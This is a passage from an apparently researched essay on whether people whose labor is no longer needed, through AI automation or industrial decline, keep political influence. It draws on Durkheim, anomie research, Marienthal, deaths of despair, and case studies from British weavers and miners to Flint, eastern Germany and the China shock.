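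The evidence on police is weaker than it looks. As the legal scholar Upendra Baxi objected in 1974, Durkheim had written that early societies often punished offenders through an assembly of the whole people, so a society could have harsh penal law without police. Baxi's objection does not explain why restitution was so common in simple societies, and that remains good evidence against Durkheim's use of law as a measure.

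In *Inside Organic Solidarity* (1983), Whitney Pope and Barclay Johnson argued that Durkheim never gave a consistent account of how differences between people produce solidarity. A baker and a farmer have reason to trade, but this does not explain why either would feel a duty to the other. If the duty comes from rules that both already accept, shared beliefs may produce the solidarity that Durkheim attributed to the division of labor.

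The abnormal forms also make the theory hard to test. Durkheim counts divided labor as normal when it brings people together, and he can usually find something abnormal about it when it sets them against each other. The serfs and enslaved workers in earlier sections had few or no rights even though they were essential to their masters, but he could classify their work as forced. He could reasonably say that solidarity has conditions, but his are so demanding that, by his own admission, no society had ever fully met them.

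The philosopher Lisa Herzog treats those conditions as central to the theory in *Durkheim on Social Justice* (2018). In her reading, a society with a highly developed division of labor needs justice if it is to have organic solidarity. People have to be able to take up work that suits them, on fair terms, before they will feel part of a common effort. On this view, a society that treats workers badly will lose their willing cooperation, but the theory does not predict that institutions will treat them well.

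That gives governments and companies a practical reason to be fair, but only while they need people's cooperation. A state that could run on machines would lose that reason, as the dependence thesis predicts. It might still have moral reasons to be fair, but those reasons could not rest only on what people contribute.

### Jobs as a source of political knowledge

Work might also support accountability by teaching people things that help them judge a government. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models voters who evaluate policies using what they know from their jobs. It takes up Adam Smith's worry, from 1776, that people confined to a few simple operations would become unable to judge their country's interests.

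In a simple version of one of Bonomi's examples, a port has customs specialists who know only about customs, transport specialists who know only about transport, and coordinators who know half as much about each. Understanding a rule on inspections requires only customs knowledge, so the customs specialists understand it best, the coordinators half as well, and the transport specialists not at all. If the two specialist groups are the same size, specialists and coordinators understand the rule equally well on average. Judging a plan to expand the port requires both kinds of knowledge, and knowing a lot about customs does not make up for knowing nothing about transport, so only the coordinators can tell a good plan from a bad one.

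Two candidates then compete for these people's votes. Designing a good policy takes effort, and that effort wins more votes if voters can recognize the result, so candidates work harder when voters' average understanding is higher. Employers, however, pay for knowledge only if it helps production. No single worker or company has much effect on an election, so neither has a reason to give up income for better-informed voting. Markets can therefore make jobs narrower than would be best for society.

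The effect of AI depends on whose work it takes over. Suppose every policy requires both kinds of knowledge, and work that combines them takes one and a half times as much labor as specialist work. In one version of Bonomi's model, the value of public services is then:

*public services = output × √(average understanding)*

The table applies this to two uses of AI that save the same amount of labor. Displaced workers move into the jobs that remain. Output and public services both start at 100.

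| | Before AI | AI does half of the specialists' work | AI does two thirds of the coordinators' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinators as a share of voters | 43% | 60% | 20% |
| Average understanding, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Output | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Public services | 100 | 166 | 96 |

In the model, automating specialists leaves more people in jobs that teach them how the parts fit together, while automating coordinators pushes people into narrow jobs. In the second case, candidates become so careless that public services get slightly worse even though the economy has grown by 40 percent. Companies would choose whichever use saved them more labor, so even a small advantage from automating coordinators can lead them to choose the option that is worse for society.

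If candidates can direct government spending to particular groups, they favor voters who understand policy well, because those voters respond more to what a candidate offers. With equal votes, a group that understands policy twice as well as another gets twice as much of this spending per person. Bonomi finds that well-informed groups may then prefer to keep others ignorant, even when sharing what they know would take no money or effort. One possible remedy is to teach specialists more than their jobs require.

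Survey evidence is consistent with people learning about policy at work, but the effects are small. In a Dutch survey, people answered 49 percent of questions about family policies correctly. Their accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher when a question was one standard deviation closer to the knowledge their occupation uses. In a European Central Bank survey, workers who supervised a team or helped with investment and strategy decisions knew more about inflation and the bank's role. Each of these duties was associated with 2.6 points greater accuracy, or 1.3 points when comparing the same person across years.

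These are only correlations. People may get supervisory duties because they are already better informed or have become more interested in the economy. The surveys also did not test whether politicians work harder for voters who know more.

The model assumes that everyone displaced by AI finds another job, so it cannot predict what would happen if most people had no job. Those people would no longer learn about policy from their work, but they would have much more time to learn about it in other ways.

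## Anomie: what losing a role does to people and to their political voice

People without jobs would have more time to follow politics, but losing their role might leave them less inclined to. Sociologists have studied these effects under the name anomie, the condition in which shared rules no longer guide or limit what people do and expect. The effects matter because votes can protect people whose work nobody needs only if those people keep voting.

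### Three theories of anomie

In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim argued that human wants have no natural limit, so people are content only if society gives them a sense of what someone in their position can fairly expect. Sudden change upsets that sense, even when it makes people richer. Suicides rose after the Vienna stock market crash of 1873, but also as Italy prospered after unification, and they were rare among Ireland's very poor peasants. Durkheim would therefore expect trouble if occupations disappeared, even if everyone kept their income, though it should ease once people had new rules to live by.

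Robert Merton argued in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) that anomie comes from a gap between goals and means. Americans were all taught to seek wealth, but many had no legitimate way to get it. They could cheat, lower their aims while still following the rules, drop out, or rebel. A guaranteed income would prevent poverty but might leave most people with no way to rise. By Merton's reasoning, they would feel the same strain as long as they thought they ought to succeed through work.

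Steven Messner and Richard Rosenfeld argued in *Crime and the American Dream* (1994) that the market crowds out other institutions. For example, parents fit family life around their jobs, and students treat school mainly as a way to get a job. In 1997 they reported that, across 45 countries, homicide rates were lower where welfare programs made people less dependent on the market. Their theory gives the most reason for hope about income without work, because families and communities might recover some of their importance. But if people still judged one another by success in the market, most would count as failures.

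### The village without work

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, lived off a single textile factory until it closed around 1930. According to Marcus, in *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to settle an argument about whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes what their team found. It was first published in German in 1933.

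The researchers made themselves useful so that people would talk to them. They gave out about 200 pieces of clothing, taught a course in pattern design, ran a free medical clinic and joined the local political groups. They kept files on all 478 families and recorded 62 life stories. Eighty people filled in time sheets, and 40 families wrote down everything they ate for a week.

Some of the researchers' methods would not pass an ethics committee today. When they suspected a mother of making her family's meals look worse than they were, a doctor would scold her for mistreating her children, and she would defend herself by describing how she really ran the household (Lazarsfeld, 1932, *An unemployed village*).

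Most families were living on about a quarter of their former wages. The team sorted them by attitude:

- Resigned families had no plans or hopes, but kept their homes in order and looked after their children.
- Unbroken families still made plans and looked for work.
- Families in despair also kept their homes in order, but had given up. One man had written 130 job applications without getting a reply, and now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating.
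- Apathetic families had let everything go, including the care of their children.

Beaumont's 1934 summary of the book puts 69 percent of the village in the resigned group, 23 percent in the unbroken group and 8 percent in the other two. Lazarsfeld's article gives 47, 14 and 39 percent. The figures probably differ because the article covers only the hundred or so families the team visited first, who were poorer than average. Resignation was the most common attitude in both counts.

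People in Marienthal wanted less, and their children asked for cheaper Christmas presents than classmates from nearby villages did. This is closer to what Merton called ritualism, in which people lower their aims but keep following the rules, than to the boundless desire that Durkheim described.

People also withdrew from public life:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Library loans, 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper, 1927–30 | −60% |
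| Social Democratic Party membership, 1927–31 | −33% |
| Membership of the German nationalist athletic club, 1927–31 | −52% |
| Membership of the workers' cycling club, 1927–31 | none |
| Membership of the cremation society, 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost does not explain these losses well. The library had stopped charging, clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing for unemployed members, and the newspaper offered the unemployed a low price. A lighter paper with the same politics cost more than twice as much and lost only 27 percent of its subscribers. The groups that kept their members offered practical benefits, such as bicycle insurance or help with funeral expenses. Some people had left the village, which would reduce membership, but those who still used the library were each reading half as many books as before.

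Turnout stayed between 92 and 94 percent, but voting was compulsory. Election campaigns became calmer, while personal spite seems to have increased. Reports to the authorities accusing villagers of working while on benefits rose from nine in 1928–29, three of them unfounded, to 28 in 1930–31, 21 of them unfounded. But neighbors also fed one another's children, and local officials thought people were about as public-spirited as before.

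Marienthal cannot show whether lost income or a lost role did the damage, because people lost both. Lazarsfeld reports an average monthly income of 34 schillings in the unbroken group, 30 in the resigned group and 23 among those who had given up, so money clearly mattered. But the team also timed people walking through the village and found that the men walked more slowly and stopped more often than the women, who were just as poor but still had households to run.

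### Unemployment and mental health

Later research covers far more people. In 2009 the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser analyzed 237 studies that compared employed and unemployed people, and 87 that followed people over time. About 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of those with jobs. Some people lose their jobs because they are already unwell, but Paul and Moser also found harm in studies of factory closures, where everyone loses their job regardless of health.

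The harm was greater for men and manual workers. It was also greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that replacing people's income prevents some of it.

### Deaths after industrial decline

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that death rates among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since 1999, after decades of decline. Among those with no education beyond high school, the rate rose by 134 deaths per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2013. Much of the increase came from drug, alcohol and suicide deaths, which they later called "deaths of despair". They blamed the slow loss of good jobs for people without degrees, and of the family and community life those jobs had supported.

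The main rival explanation is the supply of drugs. The economist Christopher Ruhm estimated in 2019 that worsening local economies explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. Abby Alpert and colleagues studied OxyContin, a powerful opioid painkiller launched in 1996. They found that overdose deaths grew more slowly in the five states whose strict prescription rules had discouraged its marketing, even though those states had also lost industrial jobs.

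Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2020) isolated the effect of jobs more directly. In 2000, Congress permanently lowered the tariffs that Chinese goods could face, which hurt some American counties much more than others because of what their factories made. The counties most exposed to Chinese competition later had about two to three more overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year than the least exposed. This is good evidence that losing industry can kill people, but the effect explains only a small part of the national rise in these deaths.

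The kind of job also seems to matter. In an interview with Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on jobs lost to trade with China and Mexico. The research found that deaths among non-elderly men rose after manufacturing job losses but not after other job losses. Finkelstein and colleagues have found that American death rates fell during the Great Recession of 2007–09, and fell most where unemployment rose most, partly because the air became cleaner. An ordinary recession therefore seems to have very different effects from the permanent loss of a town's main employer.

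Individual workers who lose their jobs can face a much higher risk of death. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs during the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the following year, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. Men whose earnings fell more also tended to die sooner, which again suggests that lost income is part of the cause.

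The collapse of industry in eastern Europe killed many more people. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 65 in 1987 to under 58 in 1994. One study of Russian towns built around a single industry found that working-age men were about 13 percent more likely to die where the state had privatized companies quickly. Gábor Scheiring and colleagues found that, across 52 Hungarian and 514 Russian towns, more men died where more industrial jobs had disappeared, partly because men there drank more. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia, but the researchers think its social policies prevented many deaths.

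Alcohol may also have been an independent cause. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking saved many lives in the late 1980s, but it had probably only delayed some of the later deaths. Russia is also an awkward test of what losing a role does, because many companies kept workers on their books but paid them late or not at all.

### Withdrawal or protest

Most research on individuals finds that unemployed people take less part in politics. Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff followed young Germans for years and found that those who became unemployed early in adulthood lost interest in politics, often for a long time. Unemployed people also vote less than people with jobs, partly because they tend to be younger and poorer.

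Yet Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that turnout in American elections tended to be higher where unemployment was higher. Both findings can be true if people who lose their jobs vote less while their worried neighbors vote more.

Some of those voters want drastic change. Sirus Dehdari found that each layoff notice for a low-skilled worker born in Sweden brought the radical right Sweden Democrats between 0.17 and 0.45 extra votes. Thomas Kurer, using data from three European democracies, found that people turned to the populist right more when they felt they were losing their place in society than when they were actually poor. During the Depression, some unemployed Germans sank into resignation, but many voted Communist.

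Parties and unions seem to make much of the difference, because they can give people without jobs something to join. But Marienthal's Social Democratic Party was strong, and it still lost a third of its members.

### Expecting AI to take jobs

People may withdraw from politics before they lose their own jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* reports that the average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, so people in most countries leaned only slightly toward pessimism. The survey also dates from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

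Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace jobs, and others that it would create them. The first group reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI. But since the experiments compared bad news with good news, they do not show how much each contributed to the gap.

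In a larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a fictional politician's pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, or, as a control, no statement. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points.

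In this experiment, reassurance discouraged people more than alarm did, which is nearly the opposite of what Granulo and colleagues found. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. Someone can lose faith in democracy in general and still want to sign a petition about jobs. We can't infer much about lasting behavior from either result. About 43 percent of people in the larger experiment said they would sign, but only around 3 percent did, and the effect on policy views was gone when Battiston and colleagues surveyed some of them again about two months later.

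Fear of AI has not clearly pushed voters toward populists. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to take their own job were no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties. They were less pessimistic than others about AI's effect on politics, perhaps because many expected AI to create other jobs in their industry. People who expected AI to reduce jobs across their industry were more pessimistic, and in Britain they were more likely to think the system was rigged.

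### Lost income or a lost role?

Retirement is a useful comparison because it also ends people's work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days and incomes changed little. People who retired from a job felt about as satisfied as before. Being without work seems to hurt most when other people expect you to have it. Durkheim's theory explains this well, since retirement comes with accepted rules about what people owe and deserve.

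To separate the effect of work from the effect of money, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh into three groups. One received weekly cash, one did simple work for the same amount, and one served as a comparison. Work improved people's well-being much more than cash alone, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But the refugees had very little else to do, since Bangladesh barred them from most jobs, so work may matter less to people with more freedom.

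Cash can help too. In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions, roughly what they would have received in basic unemployment benefits. In a survey, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for other unemployed people, and trusted politicians and the courts more. Fewer than a third of those invited responded, so who replied may partly explain the gaps. If they are real, the way a government pays people may affect their trust in it even when the amount hardly changes.

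A larger American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement faded. The money had little effect on whether they took part in politics. Most recipients kept working, so this trial tested extra income rather than the loss of a role.

In 2020, the regional employment service began testing the opposite approach in Marienthal by offering a guaranteed job to every resident who had been unemployed for a long time. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. They also had more money, so the benefits did not all come from having a role.

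About three quarters of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would quit if someone guaranteed their current salary, though a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Those who valued their work mainly for its purpose were the most reluctant to leave, and 57 percent of them said they would spend their time volunteering or caring for others if they lost their jobs. Jacobs, whose survey had support from the AI company Google DeepMind, concludes that a basic income might be necessary but not sufficient.

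These answers are hypothetical, and choosing to leave a job that still exists is different from learning that nobody needs you. A person who quits today can also expect to find other work later.

The evidence suggests that income prevents much of the harm, but that people also need a position others respect. Retired people show that this position does not have to be a job, and their high turnout shows that people can stay politically active without a job. But they usually retire after decades of work, with established voting habits and a pension they feel they have earned. Young people who had never been offered a job would start with none of these.

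## How governments treated places whose industries closed

Places whose industries closed are among the best available tests of the dependence thesis. When a mill town or a coalfield loses its industry, employers stop needing most of the people there, but those people may keep their votes, benefits and allies. If governments listen mainly to people whose work they need, we would expect them to neglect these places even when the residents can vote.

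### Weavers and machine-breakers without the vote

In the 1820s, about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton cloth on handlooms, mostly at home. By 1850, power looms had left work for only about 43,000. Pay had collapsed well before then. A weaver in Bolton earned about 33 shillings a week in 1795 and less than 6 by 1830.

Very few weavers could vote, so they petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage. The House of Commons rejected a bill in 1808. In 1811 a committee turned down petitions with tens of thousands of signatures, because it thought Parliament should not interfere in bargains over wages. Another committee took the weavers' side in 1835, but the Commons still refused to act.

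The cotton industry still relied on handloom weavers when Parliament first refused to help them. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, so machines cannot explain the early refusals. Plain weaving was easy to learn and newcomers kept joining the trade, so employers could replace any one weaver. The weavers also could not punish an MP who ignored them.

The government also used force. From 1811, workers who called themselves Luddites smashed machines in the Midlands and the north of England, including shearing frames that were replacing skilled cloth finishers in Yorkshire. In 1812 about 12,000 troops guarded the affected districts, more than the Duke of Wellington first took to fight in Portugal. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

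The statistical evidence is better for the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm laborers attacked threshing machines. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses old newspapers and farm surveys to locate the machines and compares 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

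Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected unrest, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early machines were worthwhile only for wheat, which English farmers tended not to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with less clay had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had not been more violent before then. This method implies that each recorded machine caused about six extra riots, whereas a simple comparison suggests fewer than one. The larger figure is hard to take literally because many machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of these, so one recorded machine probably stands for many others.

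Machines provoked fewer riots where laborers had alternatives. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to graze animals. In Hirschman's terms, people who could exit had less need of a violent form of voice.

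The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19. It shipped nearly 500 other people to Australia. The riots did lead some farmers to raise wages or put their machines away. An earlier version of *Rage against the Machines* reported that areas with riots were slower to adopt new technology for decades, but the published article omits that claim.

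Parish relief was these laborers' main support when farms had no work for them. The Poor Law of 1834 aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get relief, and to keep life there worse than the poorest independent laborer's. Spending on relief fell from £6.3 million in 1834 to £4 million in 1837. Local taxpayers elected the boards that ran the new system. A large property owner could have six votes, while people on relief generally had none. Many northern textile towns resisted the law and kept paying relief to people in their own homes.

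Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. But England's poor relief before 1834 was among the most extensive in Europe, and it did not prevent the riots.

### The strike that the government had prepared for

British miners had votes and unusual leverage. Their strike over pay in 1972 caused power cuts. Another in 1974 led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an early election, which he lost. In 1981, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to close some pits but quickly backed down when miners began to walk out.

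The government was not yet ready for a long strike. It had not carried out a confidential plan that the Conservative politician Nicholas Ridley wrote in 1977 (New Statesman, 2014). According to the historian John Saville (1985), the plan's main points were that the government should build up coal stocks at power stations, prepare to import more coal, encourage haulage companies to recruit non-union drivers, and equip power stations to burn oil as well as coal. An appendix recommended cutting off strikers' money.

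According to History Today's *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*, power stations had a record 34 million tonnes of coal in October 1983, and still had 23 million in March 1984, when miners went on strike against pit closures. How long such a stock lasts depends on how fast power stations use it up:

*weeks of supply = stock ÷ (weekly use − weekly deliveries)*

Suppose power stations normally burn 1.5 million tonnes of coal a week. With no deliveries, a stock of 23 million tonnes would last about 15 weeks. If the stations switched to oil and halved their use of coal, it would last 31 weeks. If some mines also kept working and delivered half a million tonnes a week, it would last 92 weeks, so the miners who kept working would triple the time the government could hold out.

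These figures are only illustrative, but the government relied on both methods. A minister told Parliament that oil produced 44 percent of the public electricity supply between April and December 1984 (Hansard, 1985). The journalist Nicholas Jones reports in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat* that by March 1983 Thatcher had heard that the electricity board could almost guarantee "indefinite endurance". In July 1984 the board's chairman promised her at least another year of power, but Jones notes in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* that this depended on coal from Nottinghamshire. Most miners there had kept working, partly because the union had refused to hold a national ballot.

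The striking miners went back to work in March 1985 without an agreement. Police had made more than 11,000 arrests during the strike, so having the vote did not protect them from a forceful response.

The miners had the same votes in 1985 as in 1974, but they could no longer cause power cuts. Their loss of influence supports the dependence thesis, but it is not a perfect test. New laws had restricted picketing, and Thatcher had a much larger majority than Heath. Still, the government evidently thought the miners' leverage mattered, because it spent years preparing to escape it and was willing to pay for oil, an expensive substitute for coal, to win the dispute.

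Public sympathy for the miners later delayed some pit closures. In October 1992 the government announced that it would close 31 of the 50 remaining pits and cut about 30,000 jobs. Huge crowds marched through London, and some Conservative MPs threatened to rebel. Ministers reprieved some of the pits, but most of those closed within a few years.

### Disability benefits in the coalfields

Britain's coal industry employed 237,000 people in 1980, and its last large deep mine closed in 2015. Miners who lost their jobs in the mid-1980s could get £1,000 for each year they had worked. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) describes what happened afterward in the former coalfields, where about 5.7 million people now live.

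Many former miners never appeared in the unemployment figures because they moved onto incapacity benefits, which support people whose health limits their work. People in poorer health tended to lose out in the competition for the remaining jobs, so claims spread beyond miners and eventually to women. In 2023, 11.3 percent of working-age adults in the former coalfields claimed these benefits, compared with 8.1 percent across Britain and 5.8 percent in South East England.

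Beatty, Fothergill and Gore (2022), in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*, estimated that about 790,000 people on incapacity benefits across Britain would probably have had jobs if the whole country had full employment. Most of them have real health problems and have given up looking for work. Counting them changes how the coalfields look:

| | Former coalfields | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
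| Official unemployment rate, 2023 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Estimated real unemployment, 2022 | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Working-age adults on any out-of-work benefit, 2023 | 16.6% | 13.3% |

The two unemployment rates are not directly comparable, because the official one leaves out people who are not looking for work. In *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants*, Beatty and Fothergill (2023) note that far more people without jobs now receive incapacity benefits than unemployment benefits. Incapacity benefits kept many families out of destitution, but probably also made it easier for governments to overlook how few jobs there were.

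The coalfields have gained jobs more recently, 220,000 of them between 2012 and 2022. Warehouses there now employ more than 175,000 people, almost as many as the mines did just before the strike. But the coalfields still have only 57 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 73 nationally. In Maerdy, an isolated village in South Wales, 38 percent of working-age adults live on out-of-work benefits. In Aylesham, a pit village in Kent, the figure is 14 percent, close to the national average. Fothergill and colleagues think Aylesham recovered mainly because the Kent coalfield was small, so neighboring towns still had jobs.

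Coalfield voters kept some influence over how governments used public money. In 2019 the Conservatives won several former mining seats that Labour had held for generations, which gave both parties a reason to compete for them. In 2024 a new Labour government transferred a £1.5 billion reserve to the miners' pension scheme, which raised the pensions of about 112,000 people by roughly a third.

The following year, the same government tried to make disability benefits harder to get. In *Where will cuts to sickness and disability benefits fall hardest?* (2025), the anti-poverty charity JRF found that Labour held 92 of the 100 constituencies with the largest share of working-age people on health-related benefits. More than 130 MPs rebelled, according to Social Care Today's *Sobering youth jobs crisis leaves Labour facing renewed welfare pressure* (2026). The government dropped its stricter test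 for the main disability payment but still cut a health supplement for most new claimants.

Many of these MPs represented other kinds of places, and some were worried about disabled people. The retreat may also be temporary. By May 2026 Alan Milburn, a former minister leading a review of youth unemployment, thought the cabinet was willing to try again.

### Flint loses control of its water

General Motors employed about 80,000 people in and around Flint, Michigan, in the late 1970s, and fewer than 10,000 by the 2010s. The city's population fell from nearly 200,000 in 1960 to about 100,000. Its tax revenue shrank, and the state cut the money it shared with cities.

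Flint's residents could still vote, but their local votes lost most of their effect in 2011, when the state appointed an emergency manager who took over the powers of the mayor and city council. Michigan voters repealed the law behind such appointments in November 2012. The next month, the legislature passed a similar law and attached some spending to it, so voters could not repeal it by referendum.

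In April 2014, under emergency manager Darnell Earley, Flint stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began using the Flint River to save money. The city did not add the chemicals that keep pipes from corroding, so lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. Residents soon complained about the water's smell and color. That October, General Motors got permission to stop using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding engine parts.

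Flint's city council voted 7 to 1 in March 2015 to return to Detroit's water, but Earley's successor called the vote "incomprehensible" and refused. The city switched back only in October, after a local pediatrician showed that more children had high levels of lead in their blood. At least 12 people died in an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that many experts link to the river water.

Elected officials might also have switched Flint to river water without anti-corrosion treatment. The council had supported a new pipeline, and the city used the river while waiting for it. The mayor had celebrated the switch, and state regulators had wrongly advised that the treatment was unnecessary. The loss of local democracy seems to have done more to delay the correction than to cause the mistake, since the council voted to stop using the river seven months before the city did.

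Residents also had little influence over the state government, because Flint had only about 1 percent of Michigan's people. Michigan reelected Governor Rick Snyder in November 2014. It is hard to say how much of the residents' treatment was due to the loss of industry, because most of them were Black and many were poor, and Michigan's civil rights commission concluded in 2017 that systemic racism had contributed to the crisis. Residents eventually got some accountability through the courts, where a judge approved a $626 million settlement in 2021, most of it from the state.

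### Eastern Germany's very large transfers

East Germany had about 9.7 million jobs in 1989, and more than 3 million had disappeared by 1993. In July 1990 it adopted West Germany's currency, with wages converted one to one, which made many of its products too expensive to sell. A government agency called the Treuhand then sold or closed thousands of state companies.

People in eastern Germany received far more help than people in Flint or the coalfields. Estimates of net transfers from the west over the first 25 years after reunification run from about 1.5 to 2 trillion euros. At 1.6 trillion, that is roughly €4,000 a year for each of about 16 million residents. More than half paid for pensions and other social benefits. In 1990, a year of pension contributions earned about 40 percent as much pension in the east as in the west, but by 2023 it earned the same amount.

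Their votes probably helped easterners get this money. They made up about a fifth of the electorate, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised them prosperity before the election of December 1990. They could also leave. Hundreds of thousands had already moved west, and demonstrators in early 1990 warned that they would follow if they did not get the West German currency. Western politicians feared a far larger migration, so part of the money was meant to persuade people to stay. National feeling mattered too, and the constitution treated similar living conditions across the country as a legitimate federal aim.

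These transfers gave easterners little control over the closures. West Germans bought most of the companies that the Treuhand sold. In 1993, potash miners in Bischofferode went on hunger strike to save their mine, which had about 700 workers. They won wide sympathy, but the mine closed at the end of the year. Large protests broke out again in the east in 2004, when the government cut benefits for the long-term unemployed, but it went ahead with the cuts after making only small changes.

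Support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany is now much higher in eastern Germany than in the west, and the party came first in all five eastern states in the 2025 federal election. Many of its voters there have jobs and were children in 1990, so job loss is at most part of the explanation.

### American places that competed with China

Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The losses were concentrated in places that made goods such as furniture and clothing. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared areas with more and less exposure to this competition. Employment rates and incomes were still lower in the more exposed areas in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports leveled off. From 2000 to 2019, income per person grew by about 1.8 percentage points less in an area with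 fairly high exposure than in one with fairly low exposure.

Some places coped much better than others. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory, North Carolina, worked in manufacturing and only 16 percent had a degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent in Raleigh-Cary, in the same state. Both faced a large rise in imports, but in areas like North Hickory employment typically fell further and stayed low for longer, and workers rarely moved away.

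Government benefits replaced only a little of the lost income. Most of the increase in benefits came from Social Security and Medicare, as people retired or qualified as disabled, while payments from programs for the poor hardly rose. The government had a program for people who lost jobs to trade, called Trade Adjustment Assistance, but in their original study of the period to 2007, Autor and colleagues found that disability payments rose more than thirty times as much as payments from this program. Autor told Mounk that the program was very limited and mainly offered training, and that Congress no longer funds it.

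*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers and found that the hardest-hit places had more than replaced their lost jobs by 2019, but the original factory workers had not recovered on average. Many stopped working or took lower-paid jobs. Women, graduates, immigrants and ethnic minorities took a large share of the new jobs, which were mostly in services such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care.

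A place can gain jobs while its employment rate falls. Suppose a town has 100 adults and 70 jobs. It loses 10 factory jobs and gains 12 service jobs, while its adult population grows to 108. It now has 72 jobs, but only 67 percent of adults work, down from 70 percent. The mayor could truthfully announce a recovery even if many of the laid-off workers were still out of work.

Voters in places hurt by import competition influenced how their representatives voted on trade. *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) studied votes in the US House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010. Members whose districts faced more Chinese competition voted for more trade protection, but did not change how they voted on anything else. The effect was strongest among members most at risk of losing their seats. Members from the more exposed districts were no less likely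 to win reelection, which suggests that the change satisfied enough voters.

This is fairly good evidence that politicians respond to people whose work is losing its value, although local factory owners also wanted protection and may have applied some of the pressure. But a politician gives up very little by voting on a bill. Congress as a whole still approved permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, and workers in the hardest-hit districts needed more help on matters other than trade.

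Later elections brought larger changes. According to *Importing polarization*, counties exposed to competition from China became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if most residents were white, and liberal Democrats if most belonged to minorities. Both kinds of county became less likely to elect moderate Democrats. Competition from China also helped nationalist parties in Europe, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025).

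In 2018 and 2019, the United States raised tariffs, a policy that representatives of areas exposed to import competition had been voting for. The research that Autor and colleagues review suggests that tariffs do little to reduce joblessness in such places. But one study found that residents of areas with more protected industries became more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2020. So some voters will reward a government for a visible response even if they don't get their jobs back.

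### Income without much control

| People affected | Work lost | Could they vote? | Main support | Influence they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers and farm laborers, 1808–37 | Most handloom weaving, much winter threshing | Very few | Parish relief, cut after 1834 | Very little |
| British coalfields | Nearly all of 237,000 jobs | Yes | Redundancy pay and disability benefits | Some over benefits and pensions |
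| Flint | About nine in ten General Motors jobs | Yes, but local officials lost their powers | Ordinary benefits, later a settlement | Little until 2015 |
| Eastern Germany | About a third of all jobs in four years | Yes | Very large transfers | Considerable over pensions and spending, little over closures |
| American areas competing with China | Up to 2.4 million jobs nationwide | Yes | Mostly Social Security and Medicare | Representatives' votes on trade |

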